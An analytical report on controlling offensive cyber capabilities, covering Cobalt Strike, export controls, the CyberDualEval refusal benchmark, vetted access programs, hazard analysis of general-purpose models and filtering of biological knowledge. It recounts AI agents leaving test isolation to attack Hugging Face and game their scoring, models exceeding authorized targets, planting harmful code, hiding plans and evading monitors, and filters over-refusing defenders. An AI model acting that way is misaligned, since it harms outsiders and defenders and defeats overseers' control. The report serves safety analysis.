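Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) reports that Cobalt Strike's share of the servers running offensive security tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025. Part of that drop came from Recorded Future tracking more tools, and the company warns that comparisons between years are imperfect. It also found that a tool called RedGuard overtook Sliver in 2025, while the Spamhaus figures show Sliver growing quickly that year. The evidence that some users switched tools is fairly good,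 but the sources disagree on which tools gained and when.

Cobalt Strike was still among the ten malware families that users submitted most often for analysis in the first half of 2026, according to Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026). Erdman had expected attackers to adopt other tools and to move their servers to countries where Fortra and the police would have more difficulty reaching them. Copyright claims would also do little against Sliver, because its licence allows anyone to copy it.

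The campaign probably made Cobalt Strike less convenient for criminals, but there is much less reason to think it greatly reduced intrusions. A better test would compare ransomware attacks on hospitals before and after the takedowns and account for attackers who changed tools.

### Export controls and the Pall Mall Process

Governments also restrict who may receive hacking tools. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 states that coordinates export controls, added items related to "intrusion software" to its control list. The controls cover systems that generate, deliver or command such software, and some of the technology for developing it. Each member applies them through its own laws, usually by requiring exporters to get a licence.

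Many security researchers feared that they would need a licence to discuss a software flaw with a colleague abroad. Aitel warned in 2016 that the controls on "technology" would end every security conference. In 2017 the members added exemptions for people who disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. The controls also exempt software in the public domain, so they are poorly suited to free tools such as Sliver. They can stop a company from selling to a suspicious buyer but do little about copies already circulating.

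Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the spread and irresponsible use of commercial hacking tools, including spyware. More than twenty states backed a voluntary code of practice in April 2025, and Fortra has also joined the process. The code could encourage governments to buy from more careful suppliers and supervise them better. It is less useful against a criminal who downloads a free tool, because there is no sale for a government to supervise.

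## AI models that find and exploit software flaws

Cobalt Strike needs a person to decide what to attack and how. By late 2026 the leading AI models could do much of that work themselves, including finding previously unknown flaws and writing attack code for them. Their makers have a good reason to offer this ability, because companies can use it to find and repair flaws before criminals exploit them, but it has proved difficult to help with repairs without also helping attackers.

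### The same search for both sides

A security researcher and an intruder both start by reading a program's code for a place where it mishandles some input, working out which input would trigger the flaw, and trying it. The researcher then writes a fix, while the intruder uses the flaw to break in. The researcher often needs the working trigger too, to convince the program's maintainers that the flaw is real and to check that the fix removes it.

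Other skills in computer security come in similar pairs:

| Skill | Use in an attack | Use in defence |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Studying a target's systems | Tracking threats and one's own weak points |
| Writing security software | Building malware | Building tools that detect or block it |
| Operating security tools | Carrying out the steps of an intrusion | Running a network's protections |
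| Understanding concealment | Staying hidden | Spotting intruders who try to hide |
| Understanding flaws | Breaking in | Removing flaws before anyone uses them |

The skills needed for attack and defense overlap only partly. Someone who knows how to hide in a network also knows what a defender should look for, but hiding and detection require different programs. The overlap is greatest in finding flaws. An automated test of a company's network produces a list of flaws that the company can repair or an intruder can use to break in.

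*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from flaw to attack into three stages and illustrates them with a 2016 flaw in the programming language PHP. A security analysis explains how one function's poor error handling can put data in the wrong part of memory. A proof of concept demonstrates the flaw by crashing PHP, but gives an attacker little beyond the crash. An exploit gives the attacker remote control of the server. The middle stage causes most of the difficulty, because some proofs of concept only crash a program while others are nearly complete exploits.

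Developers could try to leave attacking skills out of a model, but these skills seem to come with the useful ones. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, sees them increasingly as a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If so, a model made worse at breaking software would probably also be worse at writing and repairing it.

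### What the models can do

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, a level of ability that requires stronger safeguards under the company's rating system. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown flaws in a wide range of well-defended software and work out how to exploit them with little human direction.

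Irregular, an outside evaluator, also measured a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra.

Anthropic had reached a similar point in April with Claude Mythos Preview. Saebo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that engineers with no security background used it to get working exploits overnight. In November 2025 AISI had estimated that cyber abilities were doubling every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then "substantially exceeded" the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

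Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of benchmarks. Anthropic had restricted its model, whereas OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general release. The simulated networks in these tests are also easier to attack than many real ones. AISI notes that its own networks lack active defenders and defensive tools, and that its tests don't penalize attackers for setting off alerts. Success in the tests is therefore weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded bank, but better evidence that it could break into a small company where nobody reads the alerts. In an international review of AI safety, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that by February 2026 malicious groups, some linked to states, were already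 using AI tools in their operations.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and also run separate filters that monitor the traffic and block a request or pass it to a weaker model. Such a filter resembles a safety function whose safe state is giving no answer. It can mistakenly help an attacker or refuse a defender, and a test that counts only one of these errors will give the best score to a model that always refuses or one that never does.

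CyberDualEval, which Saebo and colleagues published in November 2026, has 430 tasks built on existing software flaws. A model attempts each task at three stages (analysis, proof of concept and exploit), starting afresh each time, which makes 1,290 requests. Three security experts rated every proof of concept from 1 to 4 by how far it would take an attacker towards a working attack. The team classed 587 requests as safe (analysis and proofs of concept rated 1 or 2) and 703 as risky (proofs of concept rated 3 or 4 and all exploits).

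To check the ratings, the team gave two models some finished proofs of concept and asked for exploits. A DeepSeek model succeeded on 26 of 27 tasks with proofs rated 4, compared with 15 without them. On 24 tasks with proofs rated 3, the proofs raised its successes from 14 to 17 and those of a second model, MiMo, from 11 to 18. The ratings seem to reflect how useful the proofs are for writing exploits.

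The team tested ten models. Seven were closed, available only through the developer's service or its partners, and three were open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Five of the closed models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, refused every risky request and every low-risk proof of concept. Overall, these five refused between 28% and 62% of the safe requests. The open-weight models refused at most ten requests each, and they completed 59% to 64% of the risky tasks whose results the team could check automatically.

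The benchmark's main score adds the share of safe requests accepted to the share of risky requests refused, then subtracts one. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that accepts everything scores 0. Consider a crude rule that accepts every analysis and refuses everything else. It accepts 430 of the 587 safe requests and refuses all the risky ones:

430 ÷ 587 + 1 − 1 ≈ 0.733

GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 0.724, but no model did better than a rule based only on the type of request, regardless of how dangerous the answer would be. The two closed models that sometimes helped with risky requests were not much better at telling high-risk requests from low-risk ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused low-risk proofs of concept more often than high-risk ones (93% versus 76%).

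Filters, rather than the models themselves, produced 99.5% of the closed models' refusals. Nearly all of GPT-6 Astra's refusals were immediate, but Opus 4.8 processed an average of about 247,000 tokens (short pieces of text) before it stopped. In 12 cases across two older models, the team found a working proof of concept or exploit in the workspace after the refusal. A refusal at that point does not prevent misuse if the user can open the file.

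The benchmark's labels are debatable. The experts gave identical ratings in only 52.5% of paired comparisons, although they agreed on safe versus risky in 82.4%. If specialists with time to think disagree this often, a filter's ratings will often differ from theirs too. CyberDualEval also labels every exploit request as one to refuse, although professional testers write exploits as part of their job. It labels every analysis as safe, even though finding an unknown flaw is the first half of an attack. The right label depends on who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed, which the wording of a request often doesn't show.

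Telling the model who is asking did not help much. The team added a sentence of context to the requests for 50 tasks, such as a claim that the user was on a security team or testing a client's network. Three of the five models tested this way barely changed. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, with its refusal rate falling from 55% to 21% in the worst case. Opus 5.5 still refused all the risky requests but accepted fewer safe ones. An attacker can type the same sentence, so it is weak evidence that a request is legitimate.

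### A good filter that mostly blocks honest people

Even a very accurate filter runs into trouble because attacks are rare. Suppose a developer receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious. The filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others:

Malicious requests stopped: 100 × 0.95 = 95

Legitimate requests blocked: 999,900 × 0.01 = 9,999

Share of blocked requests that are malicious: 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

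Five malicious requests get through, and more than 99% of the people the filter stops have done nothing wrong.

The 1% error rate is also misleading because the errors do not fall evenly. The filter is far more likely to block a request to find the flaw in a login page, which looks exactly like an attack, than a request for a cake recipe. If 20,000 of the legitimate requests concern security and nearly all the errors fall on them, the filter blocks about half of them, which is in the same range as the refusal rates in CyberDualEval.

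A guard on a saw barely interferes with the carpenter's work, but a filter on an AI model that finds and exploits software flaws has to withhold the capability the customer wants. As the developer makes the filter stricter, it catches more attackers but also withholds more from defenders, and no setting restricts only attackers.

Reliability standards are not much help with the five that get through. A safety function that fails on 5 demands in 100 would fall in the band for SIL 1, but a boiler does not try again with different wording. If an attacker can rephrase the request and each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, 14 attempts give a better than even chance:

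1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

Information about the account does help. Fourteen blocked attempts in a row are suspicious, and a developer that watches for them can flag those accounts and apply the filter to a group whose requests are much more likely to be malicious. Suppose the flagged accounts sent 1,000 requests, 100 of them malicious. The same filter would stop 95 attacks and block only 9 legitimate requests, so 91% of the requests it blocked would be malicious. OpenAI uses this idea with GPT-6 Astra, which it trained to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

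A developer can also check users' identities and switch the filter off for verified security professionals. Suppose these professionals send 8,000 of the 9,999 requests that the filter wrongly blocks. Exempting them cuts wrongful blocks to 1,999. But if 20 of the 100 malicious requests come from verified accounts, perhaps because someone stole a password, the filter checks only the other 80. It stops 76 attacks instead of 95, so 24 get through instead of 5. Whether that is a good trade depends almost entirely on how hard it is for an attacker to get or steal a verified account.

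### Access for vetted defenders

Differential access means controlling who can use a model's abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Developers can release weak abilities to everyone, give stronger ones to people they have vetted, and reserve the most dangerous for a few trusted organizations. Refusing everyone is also risky, because attackers may get similar abilities from a stolen or open-weight model while defenders go without.

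Both companies have widened access in stages. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview at first. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the company later let large business customers scan their own code with the next version and set aside $35 million in credits for groups that repair open-source software. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber functions to a group of testers before opening them to more defenders.

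By early December 2026 each company had a standing program with tiers. The terms below come from Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* and from OpenAI's description of its program, Daybreak:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organizations and individuals with paid accounts | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that flaws are real |
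| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organizations, up to 75 users | Authorized attacks on networks, writing exploits and offensive tools |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organizations, up to 25 users | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organizations, governments and adults applying as individuals | Fewer refusals for defensive work, mostly on models older than GPT-6.2 |
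| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organizations | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and access to special cyber models |

Individuals applying for Anthropic's lowest tier must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Approval gives them access to the Mythos models, so an independent researcher can now use a newer version of the model that Anthropic held back in April. In-house teams that want Red Team Access must document their employer's security program, give evidence of their skills, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic reviews applications for the top tier together with the US government. It still bans extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and physical damage at every tier.

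OpenAI leaves the reduced refusals off by default, and even approved customers have to enable them before making a request. Customers need another approval, in addition to Daybreak Red, to use its most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber. They may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test. OpenAI's contract terms also make customers pay for third-party claims if someone uses a customer's credentials to break the rules, which gives customers a financial reason to protect them.

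Enrolment also brings more scrutiny. Anthropic requires participants to let it store their data to check for misuse, and by default people review the requests that its automated systems flag. Organizations with an exemption from data storage can keep that exemption for internal work. OpenAI customers have to arrange such an exemption separately from their approval.

These companies can cut off a customer later, which Fortra can't do with cracked copies of Cobalt Strike. But their vetting shares a weakness with Fortra's. They check who the customer is and how good its security is, but mostly take the customer's word that it has the permission that makes a particular test lawful. A verified tester who strays into a supplier's network sends much the same requests as one who stays within the contract.

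Open-weight models limit what these measures can achieve. AISI found in 2025 that they trailed the leading models on cyber tasks by six to ten months. It later found a narrower gap, but warned that this is little evidence of whether open-weight models will match the leading models' more recent jumps in ability. Vetting by a few companies may therefore give defenders several months to repair flaws with the better models. That is valuable if they use the time, and it is a good argument for paying to repair open-source software whose maintainers have no security budget.

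### When the tool chooses the target

Vetting customers does not address danger that comes from the models themselves, as it did in July 2026 during one of OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had told AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little human direction, to exploit specified software flaws in environments that should have been isolated. According to the California broadcaster KQED, it had not told them to leave those environments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents made contact with one another and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

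Security testers usually stay within the scope of their contract because they choose the targets, understand the limit and could go to prison for ignoring it. In this case, the agents chose their own targets. METR found that they recognized the attack as outside their task and joined anyway, partly out of a general inclination to help the other agents. Having many agents was no safeguard either, since more than 90% of the 533 that were already in contact and active at the time took part. They were copies of a small number of models, so a safety engineer would expect them to share a weakness rather than fail independently.

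Hugging Face reported that the attackers reached five customer datasets. Saebo and colleagues recount that when its staff asked leading AI models for help with the response, the models refused, so the staff switched to open-weight ones. Verification might have prevented the refusals, but only if Hugging Face had sought it in advance, since Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and the intrusion lasted about two and a half.

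On 16 November California sued OpenAI over its safeguards. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but disclosed only 27 publicly (Xinhua, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*). Bonta wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make the company give up related profits. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The claim that unsafe testing is a public nuisance is interesting here because it does not depend on anyone having misused the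 product.

OpenAI has since tightened the isolation of its tests and now monitors all of GPT-6 Astra's tool use, including when customers use the model. It reports that in one of its tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in July, went beyond the authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points to worse results from outside evaluators, which OpenAI published in Astra's system card. In their simulations, Astra created fake identities and tried to plant harmful code in software that other people would install.

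Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. So a record of attacking only assigned targets is encouraging but not enough to justify loosening the isolation, which protects outsiders even when the model chooses the wrong target.

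## Hazard analysis of general-purpose models since Codex

OpenAI applied hazard analysis to a language model years before such models could break into computer networks. In 2021 it introduced Codex, a version of its GPT language model further trained on public code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. Codex wrote short programs from descriptions in plain English. OpenAI published its first findings on the hazards that year, and *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) later set out the method.

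### Testing first, hazards second

Hazard analysis usually relies on people who know the machine. Specialists can ask what "more pressure" would do to a vessel because they know what the vessel is for and roughly how vessels break. Nobody knew Codex that well. Khlaaf and colleagues admit that testing a system's abilities before assessing its risks "may seem counter-intuitive", but they argue that a traditional assessment assumes some knowledge of what the system can do and how it fails, which was missing for language models.

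When given programming tasks of increasing difficulty, Codex coped with two or three variables that depended on one another but struggled with four or more. It could write a single function but not the software for a whole aircraft. It never produced correct code for several processes that run at once and have to take turns. Changing one word of a request could turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a human expert had to interpret the output.

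The team then used these results to estimate how likely each hazard was. This works well while a model is weak, because nobody can misuse it for a task it cannot do, such as writing a missile's guidance software. Once the model can do the task, the tests give little idea of how many people will ask it to.

### What the team ranked highest

The team took its five probability levels from MIL-STD-882E and widened the severity categories to include manipulation, discrimination and serious errors of judgment. It published three sample ratings:

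| Hazard | Rating at first | Proposed controls | Rating with controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex helps malicious people build weapons or aerospace systems | Catastrophic, improbable | Limits on the number of requests and on generating helper functions | Major, improbable |
| Codex writes code that treats some groups unfairly | Critical, probable | Usage rules, blocked outputs, documentation, better training data | Critical, occasional |
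| Codex adds bugs to code that already contains some | Critical, probable | Code analysis tools, further training, documentation | Critical, occasional |

Unfair code and added bugs ranked highest. Both were rated "critical, probable", which the team's criteria treated as unacceptable and grounds for stopping operations at once. With controls, both dropped to undesirable, which left the decision to senior managers. The weapons hazard needed only a management review, because Codex was not good enough to help much. If a better model had raised the likelihood to "occasional", that hazard would also have been unacceptable.

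Some of these ratings are hard to defend. Limiting requests might slow down someone designing a weapon, but it would not make the finished weapon less deadly, so it is odd that the severity falls while the probability stays the same. The severity categories are also broad. "Direct harm" counts as catastrophic, alongside death, and the paper's examples of direct harm include abusive text that makes someone suffer. The paper acknowledges that there was often no data from which to calculate probabilities, and that the effect of each control on the ratings is an open question.

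Beyond the samples, the team worried that programmers would trust Codex too much and stop checking its work, or "falling asleep at the wheel". The team also listed insecure code, disinformation that was cheaper to produce, and the loss of programming jobs. Codex could cause job losses by working well, and no safety function could prevent them without making Codex less useful to the employers who wanted it.

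OpenAI could apply some mitigations immediately, including request limits, output filters, customer checks, warnings about the model's weaknesses, and short delays to encourage programmers to read a suggestion before accepting it. Others, such as removing code useful for surveillance or deepfakes from the training data, needed research. The team saw request limits as a primary tool until it was confident about the other hazards, and accepted that the limits would also hold back honest developers.

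### Harm from a system that does what it should

In March 2023 Heidy Khlaaf, one of the framework's two lead authors, criticized it in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023). She found its list of hazard sources too general to lead an analyst to particular hazards. She also found it unclear how to apply the framework to a model with a great many uses.

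Khlaaf mainly criticizes AI researchers' habit of calling a system safe if it does what people intend. A program that ranks job applicants exactly as an employer asked may still shut out people with disabilities. She argues that safety must cover harm from the intent itself as well as harm from failing to carry it out. By that definition, a shell exploding as intended is a safety matter, although MIL-STD-882E excludes it.

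Khlaaf also thinks that AI researchers have borrowed the wrong tools. In failure modes and effects analysis, for instance, engineers go through a machine part by part and work out how each could fail. This suits a relay, which wears out at a rate its maker can estimate by testing other relays. Software instead fails because of design mistakes, which are harder to find in machine learning because engineers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Many of the usual software checks have no equivalent yet for machine learning models.

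The number of possible uses makes hazard analysis harder still. Khlaaf calls the risks of general models "intractable" to evaluate unless someone defines the conditions in which the models will operate. Aviation authorities certify particular aircraft designs against specific requirements, not vehicles in general. She therefore proposes giving each AI system an operational design domain, as carmakers do for self-driving cars, and assessing risk separately for each application.

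### A coding assistant in a hospital

To see what this achieves, imagine a hospital whose two programmers use a coding assistant to maintain the software that calculates children's drug doses. The hospital might fill in Khlaaf's five headings like this:

| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Application | Human health: dose calculations for children |
| Users and others involved | Two programmers, a pharmacist who checks formulas, nurses, patients |
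| Vector, or where harm can enter | Training data, the hospital's existing code, the programmers' requests |
| Protected characteristics | Age, sex, disability |
| Assets | Patient records, the dosing software, stored passwords |

With the domain this narrow, hazards are easy to find. Suppose the records give weights in pounds, but the assistant writes a formula that expects kilograms. A child weighs 20 kilograms, or 44 pounds, and needs 15 milligrams of a drug per kilogram:

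Correct dose: 15 × 20 = 300 milligrams

Dose with the error: 15 × 44 = 660 milligrams

Ordinary safety engineering can deal with the risk of a wrong dose. The software can reject any dose above a maximum for the child's age, the pharmacist can test each new formula on cases with known answers, and the hospital can keep the assistant away from the live system. Nobody wants the wrong dose, so the hazard can be separated from the product's function.

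Fixing the domain also lets the hospital estimate the rate of dangerous errors. If it replayed 300 typical past requests and found no such errors, it could be 95% confident that the rate for such requests was below about 1%, since the upper limit after n tries without a failure is roughly 3 ÷ n. A rate of 1% would be too high without the later checks. The same test means much less for a general model, because nobody can say what a typical request to it looks like.

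The work remains considerable. Khlaaf asks assessors to go through every heading and consider how the entries interact. Her basic list has 17 application areas, 8 kinds of people, 6 vectors, 19 protected characteristics and 7 kinds of asset. Taking one from each gives:

17 × 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 108,528 combinations

Choosing a single application reduces this to 6,384. An assessor could dismiss most of them quickly but would still have to estimate how likely the remaining hazards are, a problem Khlaaf leaves to future research.

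### What is left of "general purpose"

Writing down a domain does not remove any of the model's abilities. The hospital's assistant might still be able to write ransomware, or a script that copies every patient record to a memory stick. A self-driving car approved only for motorways can check its position on a map and turn off self-driving anywhere else. The hospital can do something similar by giving the assistant access only to certain files. This helps less against one of the hospital's own programmers, whose request for a script to steal the records may look just like a request for a backup script.

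In practice the hospital no longer has a general-purpose product, so its engineers can assess the assistant much as they would other software. The model's maker still has a general-purpose product, because it sells the same model to customers whose uses it does not know, and perhaps to the public through a chat service, where people keep finding new uses. The hospital's assessment does not cover these other uses.

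Khlaaf could reply that makers should not sell a model for uses that nobody has assessed, just as airlines may not fly uncertified aircraft. That reply would be consistent, and EU law partly follows the same idea by regulating AI systems according to their intended purpose. But many customers pay for help with tasks that nobody listed in advance, so a strict domain would remove the risk by removing much of what they pay for. I expect the approach to work best for customers who need the model for a fixed job and would lose little by giving up its other uses.

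### Whose plan counts

Khlaaf recommends building on MIL-STD-882E because it deals with whole systems instead of single parts, but its definitions are harder to transfer to AI. The standard ties a hazard to an "unplanned" event. That term is clear enough for an artillery shell, because the department that buys it and the soldiers who fire it belong to the same organization and share a plan. It is less clear for an AI model, because the customer who plans the harm may be someone the AI company has never met.

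Suppose one of the hospital's programmers uses the assistant to write ransomware and locks the patient records. The programmer planned this, but the maker, the hospital and the patients did not. If an analyst goes by the programmer's plan, the attack is not a mishap, and the analysis could leave out almost all deliberate misuse. Going by the maker's plan brings the attack into the analysis, and somebody then has to estimate its probability.

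The Codex team included malicious users without discussing the word "unplanned", and Khlaaf's 2023 definition of a hazard drops it. Including these users is the better choice for an AI company, which would otherwise have an excuse to ignore the people most likely to cause serious harm. But likelihood levels such as "occasional" and "remote" then have to describe people who choose when to act and try again if they fail.

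Judging hazards against the maker's plan still leaves out harm that maker and customer both intend. If an employer buys a coding assistant to replace half its programmers, the job losses are part of the plan. One way around this is to define harm by what the affected people want. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) defines a loss as a harmful or costly outcome that the affected parties do not want, and avoids the word "accident" so as to include deliberate misuse. An army could hardly adopt that definition, since the enemy soldiers it shells are also affected parties. The paper's definition of an incident also still includes the word "unplanned".

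### Unsafe commands instead of broken parts

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson developed, is a method for finding commands that could be unsafe even when every part works. Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them. They draw a diagram of who controls what, with arrows for commands and feedback. The controllers can be people, teams, programs or AI agents. The analysts then ask when giving or failing to give each command would be unsafe, and finally why a controller might do so.

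In the hospital, one such command is the pharmacist's approval of a change to the dosing software. STPA considers four ways in which it could be unsafe:

| Possibility | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives the command | The correction of a wrong formula waits all weekend for approval |
| Giving it causes the hazard | The pharmacist approves the formula that confuses pounds and kilograms |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The approval comes after the new formula is already in use |
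| It lasts too long or stops too soon | The approval remains valid after the assistant edits the formula again |

An analyst who asked why the pharmacist approved the wrong formula might find that the screen showed weights without units, that forty other changes were waiting, and that the pharmacist believed the assistant had already tested them. Nothing has broken, so showing the units would help more than buying a more reliable computer.

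Mylius tried STPA on a hypothetical AI agent working inside an AI company. Most commands were unsafe in several ways, and the causes included human weaknesses and conflicts between an organization's goals as well as technical faults. AI companies' safety frameworks at the time mentioned workshops and expert forecasts but described no systematic way of finding hazards. Mylius recommends that companies publish their methods and start with a small trial by one or two people. In a Google trial that concerned the reliability of its services rather than AI safety, two engineers found defects while working part-time for five months. Finding those defects earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

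The evidence that STPA finds more than other methods is still limited. Mylius compared the results with an existing sketch of a safety argument that was not meant to be complete, so it is not surprising that STPA added to it. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, mention two other applications, to a system that monitors drug prescriptions and to face recognition in criminal justice. Both analyses revealed hazards that people had overlooked, but each system had a specific task.

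STPA is better suited to deliberate misuse than a list of failing parts, because its diagram can include a user with bad intentions. The diagram might show that a maker learns nothing about what happens to code once a customer has copied it. STPA is less helpful for finding a remedy. Analysts turn each hazard into a rule by reversing it, so "the model helps attackers" becomes "the model must not help attackers". The maker still has to tell attackers from defenders, which today's filters do badly. Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, analysts also have no further commands from the maker to examine.

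### What the standards on AI cover

Standards committees have focused on a narrower problem, the use of AI in and around safety functions. ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers three situations: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps engineers design safety functions. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, property or the environment. Unfair code, one of the two top hazards in the Codex samples, would often fall outside this definition.

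*Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Bureau of Indian Standards' identical national edition of TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop Class I with existing safety standards and Class II with additional methods. For Class III, the committee knew of no methods that would reduce risk enough, unless engineers isolate the AI so that it cannot affect the safety function. A large language model would probably fall into Class III, because its learned parameters are too complex for anyone to analyse and verify.

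A general-purpose model can still be used near dangerous equipment. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend placing as little trust as possible in the AI and surrounding it with simpler systems that engineers can check thoroughly. For example, a conventional limit switch can stop a robot arm from leaving its work area, whatever commands the language model sends. Such a guard needs a clear definition of an error, such as crossing the edge of the work area. No simple device can recognize whether a piece of attack code is for an authorized test. For general-purpose AI, Bloomfield and Rushby rely more on recovering from failures and learning from them, which they consider unsuitable where the harm would be irreversible. They also call for new methods of hazard analysis designed for AI.

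A more demanding document, TS 22440, is in preparation because, according to the British standards body BSI, existing functional safety standards do not fully cover AI in safety-critical systems. Part 1 will contain requirements for engineers to use alongside those standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. DIN also lists Part 2, which gives guidance, as a project. Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, contains examples, and the comment period on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026.

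TS 22440 covers the same three situations as TR 5469, so even when it is finished it will not cover what an AI company should do about a customer who wants ransomware. It may settle a more ordinary worry about having to justify the use of AI in a safety function. Kindermann (2025), head of functional safety at a German sensor maker, observes in *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* that an engineer who uses AI in a safety function today would have to explain why after an accident, but that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use it.

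### Is AI safety a branch of safety engineering?

*What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that AI safety is not limited to safety engineering. The paper counts any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI as AI safety. It describes safety engineering as a set of methods for identifying hazards, estimating how likely they are and suggesting ways to reduce the risk. If AI safety included only work that uses these methods, it would exclude philosophical research on which values an AI system should follow, as well as proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

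This argument is compatible with a weaker claim that many engineers make, that AI developers should learn from safety engineering. Harding and Kirk-Giannini attribute the stronger view to Laura Weidinger and colleagues, who hope that a broad version of safety engineering can unite researchers who study present harms with those who study extreme future risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also want these groups to work together, but without requiring a shared method. They care about the label because it affects which research gets funded and which experts governments consult.

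Unlike most, Khlaaf excludes alignment, the effort to make AI systems follow human goals and values, from safety because she regards it as a matter of meeting requirements. She is right that a system can meet its requirements and still hurt people, but it can also hurt people by failing to meet them, and her own definition of safety includes such failures. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which nobody had asked them to do. Research that made agents keep to their assigned task would have reduced that harm, so it is strange to exclude it from safety.

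Deliberate misuse is another reason to look beyond engineering. An engineer can measure how many attackers a filter stops and how many honest testers it blocks, but how to balance the two also depends on the law, what criminals can get elsewhere, and whose losses matter more. Safety engineers already rely on other people for some decisions of this kind, such as what accident rate is tolerable.

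## Biological knowledge in AI models, removed or guarded

Deciding who may use a capability is especially hard in biology. A model's knowledge of viruses can help a researcher design a vaccine, but some of that knowledge could also help someone make a weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

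Developers have tried two ways to make this hazard separable again. They can keep the knowledge out of the model, as a machine builder designs out a sharp edge, or leave it in and put a guard around it.

### Leaving the knowledge out

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. A developer can filter that collection before training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the most detailed public test of such filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

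The team compiled a list of terms from papers on hazardous biology. In the main stage of training, it dropped every document that contained at least two of them, 8.42% of the total. In a shorter final stage, one version of the filter used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that it judged harmless. The classifier needed less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team tested the models with multiple-choice questions on topics that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Many of the answers could be guessed without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest of the four options scored 46%, so the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a stricter format, where a model rates each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce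 their general knowledge or common sense.

Anthropic's own experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%:

(30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.67

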